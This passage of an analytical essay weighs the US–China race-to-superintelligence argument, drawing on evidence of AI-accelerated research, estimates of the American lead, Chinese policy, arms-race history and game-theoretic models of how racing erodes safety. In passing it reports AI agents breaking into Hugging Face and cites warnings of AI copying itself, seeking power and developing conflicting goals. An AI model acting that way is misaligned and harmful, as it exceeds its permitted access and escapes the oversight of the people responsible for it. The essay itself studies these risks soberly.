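METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is the best evidence that the loop has started. The main public support for this finding is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR also saw nothing likely to block further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during its researchers' 11 weeks at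 the company.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-off jump from a much bigger training run. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the main reasons are in the part that Anthropic removed.

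The lower figure matters for the second premise because METR thinks Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors rather than pulling away from them. Even if METR is right that speed has doubled once, that is only the first step in the example above, where it doubles repeatedly. METR did warn that repeated doubling could happen. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed a threshold it set itself, with AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

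METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

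Research also involves judgment, and the models did much worse at that. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models on the results.

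Companies' internal figures suggest that AI is less useful in real research than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts their 50% horizon on real work at around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the error is growing. He is probably right about how much AI can do now. But success at these tasks doubled in seven months, and agents with a three-hour horizon may still speed up a laboratory's research a great deal, because it can run thousands of them.

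Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed in the weeks after the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any help from AI as self-improvement. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements.

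AI is clearly helping to build better AI. But a small lead would become a huge one only if each improvement made the next one come faster, and there is much less evidence of that.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to a year. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026, and Amodei wrote in September that it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In December, the AI research writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, which nobody outside the companies can download. Epoch AI had found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

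Raschka's estimate uses overall benchmark scores, while Epoch AI's covers only hacking. A developer can probably catch up faster on popular tests, which everyone trains for, than on hacking. Neither estimate strictly compares countries. The best open-weight model is Chinese, but Chinese companies may have better models that they keep private.

American companies certainly hold back some of their best models. METR's researchers saw results for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had used. A comparison of public models will understate the American lead if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing their best models. Anthropic can include its unreleased models when it estimates the lead, but it has to guess what its Chinese competitors are holding back.

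A month's lead also matters more when progress is faster. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a year's lead did before October 2025. That is a valuable advantage in business and hacking. But if the leader's pace stays at twice the old one, six months is very little time to overpower a country like China.

### How rivals catch up

Stealing a model is the quickest way to catch up. Training a model can cost billions of dollars, but its weights, the numbers that training produces, fit in a computer file. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, lists some early incidents in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published. Someone reportedly hacked OpenAI in 2023, and American prosecutors charged a Chinese national in 2024 with stealing AI trade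 secrets from Google. Neither case is known to have involved the weights of a leading model. But only the top level of a widely used five-level scale of AI security would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and do not expect them to fix this within a few months.

Theft would be especially damaging during a feedback loop, because the stolen model could do AI research. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. If China had a tenth of America's compute, it would start with the same model but advance more slowly, because it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

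The leader can stop competitors from training on its best model's outputs by keeping that model private, though it then loses the income from selling access. Published research and employees who change jobs also spread ideas. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's report removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts may well have protected its methods, but any competitor could still learn from the published conclusion that using AI for research works.

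Following is usually cheaper than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that extra compute and data bring smaller and smaller gains, so each step forward costs the leader more than it costs a follower to repeat. This might change if AI systems kept discovering much better training methods and the leader kept them secret. That would be the most dangerous kind of lead and, because of the secrecy, the hardest for outsiders to see. A rival that did see it might attack the leader's data centres instead of trying to catch up.

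### Turning better AI into power

Superintelligent AI would still need factories to make most weapons. In the same collection, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives the example of an AI system that finds a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. Somebody would have to build the production lines, and then an army would have to reorganise its units, train people and make thousands of small decisions on which its departments disagree. He concludes that AI's most important military effect may be to help whichever country can reform its defence industry fastest, and that the speed of reform depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

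Suppose a factory for these drones takes 18 months to build and each country starts as soon as its AI has produced the design. A country with a three-month lead in AI would get its drones three months before its rival, but the rival would have most of those 18 months to notice the factory and prepare a defence. A new hacking method, however, can be used as soon as a country's AI finds it. A country with a short lead could therefore do far more damage by hacking than with drones, at least until its victims repaired their systems.

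Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a country with slightly worse AI but better institutions could become stronger than the country with the best AI.

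Their argument is most convincing for hospitals, courts and ordinary companies. A government at war can ignore many of the rules and habits that slow these institutions down, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories. Many researchers also expect very fast change. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. That would transform the world, but five years is much longer than any current estimate of the American lead.

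### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A country that falls behind in AI can still threaten to destroy the leading country's cities if its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this threat of a second strike with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share Aschenbrenner's view that AI could remove this threat by finding hidden launchers or perfecting missile defence.

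Fearon thinks they are probably wrong, even about superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores almost simultaneously, and nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale. Suppose the target has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. The chances might not be independent, since one flaw in the attacker's software could spare dozens of launchers at once. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds without real tests.

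The threatened country could also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, and missiles that change course unpredictably. Submarines could hide in inland lakes such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, out of reach of an enemy's navy. A perfect missile defence would not stop somebody from smuggling a bomb into a port, as criminals already smuggle drugs. Worries about American missile defences have already helped push Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean. To prevent hacking, a country could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

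Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks discussion becomes pointless if people may imagine any power they like for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They borrow a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a fair warning against certainty, but it is no reason to think that the leading country would find a decisive method within a lead of a few months. That country would also need time to build sensors and interceptors, and its rival could use that time to hide more weapons.

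Fearon's argument applies to far fewer countries than it may seem to. His best example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A country that leads in AI might be unable to conquer China but still able to dominate most countries that lack nuclear weapons, especially those with no nuclear-armed ally. Fearon also accepts that better targeting could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan. So the leader could gain a great deal without a decisive strategic advantage.

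### The American nuclear monopoly

Officials and experts regularly compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which discusses how appropriate the comparison is. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That four-year monopoly was far longer than any estimate of today's lead in AI.

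Japan surrendered within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, though historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The American nuclear monopoly did much less to control the Soviet Union. During the four years it lasted, Stalin helped communists take power across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Churchill believed in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. He may have been right, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked without it.

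The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, all unassembled, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender or prevent the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

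The monopoly also ended sooner than most American officials expected. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Soviet scientists were very capable, but they also had detailed information from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. The first Soviet device closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could help a leader. AI could help design better AI, and a company can copy a new model onto all its suitable chips almost immediately, so it could use its advantage on a large scale without waiting years. Each atomic bomb, by contrast, needed scarce plutonium or uranium. But China now has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1948.

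The American government could have tried to make its nuclear monopoly permanent. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested in the 1940s that it threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of them. President Truman did not do so. A short lead in AI would become lasting dominance only if the leader used it to stop everyone else's projects, so the leader would face the same choice with less time to make it. This is a problem for people who want a democracy to win because it would use its power with restraint, since that restraint would make its lead less likely to last.

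## Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The third premise of the race argument is the stronger claim that China is trying to be first to superintelligence. A country can spend heavily on factory robots, chatbots and facial recognition without having that aim. Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence, but there is much less evidence that the state is funding it.

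Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Hawking opened in 2016, concludes in his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote the chapter, add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The idea could still be true even if only Americans promote it, so we have to look at what China plans, funds and builds.

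### What the government plans

China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which its cabinet published in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption, with new smart devices and AI agents supposed to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI, but only to promise that China will "explore development paths" for it. The planners would probably have used firmer wording if they had settled on a route, such as training ever larger language models.

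The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that surpasses people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries benefit from such technologies by using them widely, and having them first matters fairly little.

In June 2026, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Communist Party journal, that people want AI to extend human abilities, not to become a second, independent kind of mind. He admitted that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips, and argued that it should find a path that doesn't rely on using ever more chips and electricity. But a country that can't get enough chips has good reason to say it doesn't need them, so Yang's article is weak evidence of what China would do if it had more.

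Other official writing is more competitive. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a government research institute, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in 2026 that President Xi Jinping considers faster AI development a strategic question. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places China in the first tier of AI countries and describes the present as a critical window. In July Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentator on *Qiushi*'s website wrote that home-grown technology, strong industry and practical applications would make it run fast.

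These writers want China to lead in AI as a whole. Some Chinese strategists also hope to gain influence by giving models away. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares this to Mao's tactic of surrounding the cities from the countryside, with foreign developers and poorer countries as the countryside. David Sacks similarly hopes that the world will run on American technology. A country could gain this kind of influence without building superintelligence.

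### What the state pays for

Chinese spending on AI is far below American spending. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including from its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That was an enormous sum for a Chinese company, but it comes to about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an average of $90 billion each in 2025. The Chinese government set up a national fund for AI companies in January 2025, but it had only 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.

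China may not want superintelligence enough to pay for it, or it may want it badly but be unable to buy the chips. How the government uses the chips it can get helps show which is true. A government that was short of chips and in a hurry would pool them and give them to its best team. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. Local governments instead built data centres all over the country, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

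The best evidence that Beijing was not racing for superintelligence in 2025 is probably that it turned away an American chip. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This helped Chinese chipmakers, which makes sense in a long contest where independence from American suppliers matters more than the next model. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within two or three years would have had very little reason to refuse it.

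The state funds some research on AGI, including at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. But Zhu doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks an AI system needs a body that can act in the physical world, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, agrees. If they are right, the American lead in chips matters less than people in Washington assume. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication.

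### What the companies say

Alibaba has the most explicit plan. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and the final goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

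Other Chinese developers began talking openly about recursive self-improvement in 2026. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This would explain why their leaders seem relaxed about self-improving models. People who expect self-improvement to produce a very good engineer have less to fear, and less reason to race, than those who expect a system that could defeat an army.

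Wu was also speaking to customers at a conference where Alibaba sells cloud computing. The Cipher Brief article describes mostly ordinary commercial motives. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing AI for businesses, MiniMax earns about 70% by selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract cloud customers. But American companies started with a similar mixture of grand aims and ordinary products, and a company could still build a self-improving system while trying to please its shareholders.

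The Chinese state could also take over a private company's successful project. Chinese law lets the government requisition civilian property for national defence, and companies rarely refuse its requests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. So the government already treats these people as a national asset, even though it lets them work for competing companies and publish much of what they learn.

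### What the armed forces buy

The Chinese armed forces are buying a lot of AI. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer. Researchers connected with the armed forces were working on drone swarms, robot dogs, target recognition and software to help commanders make decisions.

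An army would want all of these even if superintelligence were impossible, and the American armed forces are buying much the same things. The purchases are therefore poor evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first, though they are good evidence that it would use better AI for military purposes, which affects how bad it would be if China won the race.

Chinese security officials worry about American AI. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *Qiushi* that listed six kinds of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers. Trivium China (2026) quotes his view that AI's use in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. A defence ministry spokesman said that China opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's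 *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. China did not have the lead at the time, so it gave nothing up by taking this position. But these officials may well be sincere about their fears, and frightened governments are more likely to start racing.

### What Beijing said in the autumn of 2026

Beijing gave little encouragement to Amodei's call on 12 September for AI companies to slow down. Two weeks earlier a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had accused Anthropic of bad behaviour, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering".

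Chen published another essay on 13 September, too soon after Amodei's to be much of a reply. He worried most about people using AI to disrupt society with deepfakes and propaganda, then about cyberattacks, and didn't mention extinction. Mint's *Can AI replicate, grow powerful and become a threat to human race?*, which draws on Reuters, reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's essential infrastructure. Someone with these worries has a reason to want equally good Chinese models, whatever he believes about superintelligence.

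Many people in Chinese technology circles think American companies exaggerate the danger of AI to slow down their competitors, according to Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* report. The summary also says Chinese officials are calm because they find it hard to imagine a technology stronger than the state, which can cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones. Officials who think like this may underestimate the risk of losing control. They also have little reason to believe that superintelligence would let America dominate them, and so little reason to race.

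Then on 16 November *Qiushi* published a much starker warning. According to jacquesthibs, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party members generally treat *Qiushi* articles as political guidelines, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026).

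Others may read the article as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article did not call for slowing down. Some of its content was not new. In 2024 China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that included the possibility that future AI systems would copy themselves and seek power. In February 2026, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in the official newspaper China Daily, carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that loss of control was a real risk, but that nobody should respond by refusing to develop AI.

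If the November article had set a new Party line, other officials would soon have repeated it. Two weeks later Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy, wrote about AI safety in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. He quoted Xi's instruction to keep AI under human control and listed loss of control among the risks, but he didn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. One article by a provincial official can't settle whether the line has changed. It fits the view that Party writers are now allowed to discuss the danger but that Beijing has not decided to act on it.

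The article seems less comforting in light of Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that the CCP would eventually recognise the importance of AGI and then race for it. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have more reason to fear superintelligence, but also more reason to fear that America will have it first.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Suppose American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing. They speed up their own work, restrict China's access to chips and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese leaders don't know that this is a response to a mistake and conclude that a hostile power is trying to build a decisive weapon, so they pool their chips and start a national project. American intelligence agencies then detect the project and report that China was racing all along.

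Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China is already racing, and that if it isn't, an American sprint has a 50% chance of making it start. If America sprints, the chance that China races becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

America causes two-thirds of the cases in which China ends up racing. But in each of them, American planners would find the Chinese project they had predicted, and nobody could prove that it had been avoidable.

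The United States built the atomic bomb because scientists feared, with good reason, that Germany would build one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. That summer the US Army took over the American project and began to expand it. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as Germany.

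The Americans learned in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and no prospect of one soon. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies to investigate the German project, concluded this from captured papers he read in Strasbourg. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that they would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. Only Rotblat is known to have left the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone. By then the project had a huge workforce, the United States still had to defeat Japan, and officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

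So a race can start from a reasonable fear and continue after that fear is gone. People who want to race now and stop if China turns out not to be racing should explain who would end the race, and when. An AI project would be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project in one respect, because it would also be making money.

The fear of a "missile gap" was less justified. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from secret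 spy flights, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

New satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number at about four. The United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this. Despite its lead, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that his country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By the early 1970s the gap Kennedy had warned about did exist, with about 1,500 long-range land-based missiles in the Soviet Union to America's 1,054. The Soviet Union might have built that many even if America had built fewer.

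Khrushchev's boasts are a reason to be cautious about Eddie Wu's speech too. Both men had good reasons to exaggerate, and foreigners had good reasons to believe them. Wu's claims are harder to check, though. Analysts could count Soviet missiles in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its computers are training a superintelligence or recommending videos.

### Hidden programmes and changes of aim

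Nobody has published good evidence of a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence. People who still want to race can reply that governments hide their most important projects, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A Chinese project could use ordinary commercial data centres, so outsiders would see nothing new. The lack of evidence is therefore not proof that no project exists, but assuming that one is hidden would justify racing against any country at any time. China also has far less compute than the United States, so a project large enough to win would take a big share of China's compute away from companies whose customers would notice.

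A better reply is that China could decide to race later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Sixteen months later China published its plan to lead the world in AI. A government's aims can change in weeks, as Stalin's did after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb. If America gave up its lead because China wasn't racing, and China then started, America might be the one that had to catch up.

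If China starts racing, the danger depends on how fast America is moving at the time and how soon it notices. With a six-month lead and the same top speed as China, America would have six months to notice and respond if it had stopped completely, or a year if it was moving at half speed. At full speed, it would stay ahead whether or not it noticed, but it might have started the race itself. Better intelligence about China could therefore let America move more slowly without a greater risk of being overtaken.

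Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret project when scientists stop publishing research on the subject. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies still publish many of their models and methods. If several of the best companies stopped at once, they might only be protecting their profits. The third premise would be much easier to believe if their leading researchers also moved to one government laboratory and the state began to collect chips from their data centres.

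## How racing changes the risk of catastrophe

A nation that cannot tell whether its rival is racing still has to decide how fast to go. The race argument's fourth premise is that racing does not add more danger than it removes. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out when this is true. These models take the danger of superintelligence as an input, so they can't be used to estimate it, but they can show which other facts matter and by how much.

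### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, both can keep holding back as long as each trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma better describes a race to superintelligence.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the same race can be either game. Suppose a country gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, −1 if a rival does, −9 if whoever builds it loses control, and 0 if nobody builds it. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one country's average payoff at two levels of danger.

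| Who races | Winner has a 5% chance of losing control | Winner has a 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the risk of losing control is 5%, a country does better by racing alone than it does when both hold back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, both countries do best when both hold back, and each will do so if it trusts the other to do the same. The change from the first situation to the second happens at 10%, but it would happen at 1% if losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good.

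Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, argues that countries could deter each other from building AGI only if the danger were far above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but Ash says that for people who fear AGI, building it is the same as firing it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The post correctly replies that restraint can be stable once the danger passes 10%, however bad it is to lose the race. But Ash is right that fear of losing makes restraint harder to achieve, because a country with more to lose must be surer that its rival will hold back too. If the danger is 20%, the country in the table should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, it would need to be 71% sure.

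In this model, a country whose rival is racing always does best to race too, because holding back alone does not reduce the danger. In other models, each racer chooses how careful to be, and a careful country sometimes wins.

### How competition wears down safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its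 rivals, so a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that µ is 2 and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. If it wins, though, the risk of disaster is one point higher. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the cut adds half a point of risk on average, and the gain doesn't outweigh that even when enmity is 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the cut adds only a fifth of a point. A team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the risks it would take if it won, so at that enmity every team cuts its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

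The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, with µ still at 2. It compares how much worse a disaster would be than one's own success with how much worse a rival's success would be.

| Teams | Disaster compared with a rival's success | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equally bad | 0% | 33% | 42% |
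| 2 | Twice as bad | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | Ten times as bad | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | Equally bad | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | Twice as bad | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | Ten times as bad | 0% | 3% | 12% |

*Chance of disaster.*

The percentages mean little on their own because µ is invented. A larger µ makes skill matter more than cutting corners and always lowers the risk. The comparisons are more useful. Less enmity always makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous.

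Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and it is often more dangerous when everyone can see everyone's progress than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it thinks it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's progress is public, the strongest team cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But as the third row shows, two teams that fear disaster far more than they fear each other are safer if they can see each other's progress.

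### What rivals should know about each other

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research also involves luck. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a weaker country sometimes wins. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country gains more by cutting corners on safety.

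In their model, when each country's capability is made public, countries may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and slash safety to win. Publishing this information makes disaster less likely overall unless the race is very decisive, in which case the second effect is stronger.

Their example of low decisiveness is the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily and became secretive. They use South Africa to show that secrecy can prevent a race, because it had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. But they chose these few cases to illustrate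 the model, so the cases can't test it.

If a few months' lead in AI would not bring lasting dominance, openness should help on average across all possible gaps between two countries. But the United States and China already know that they are within about a year of each other, and public information does the most harm when the race is that close.

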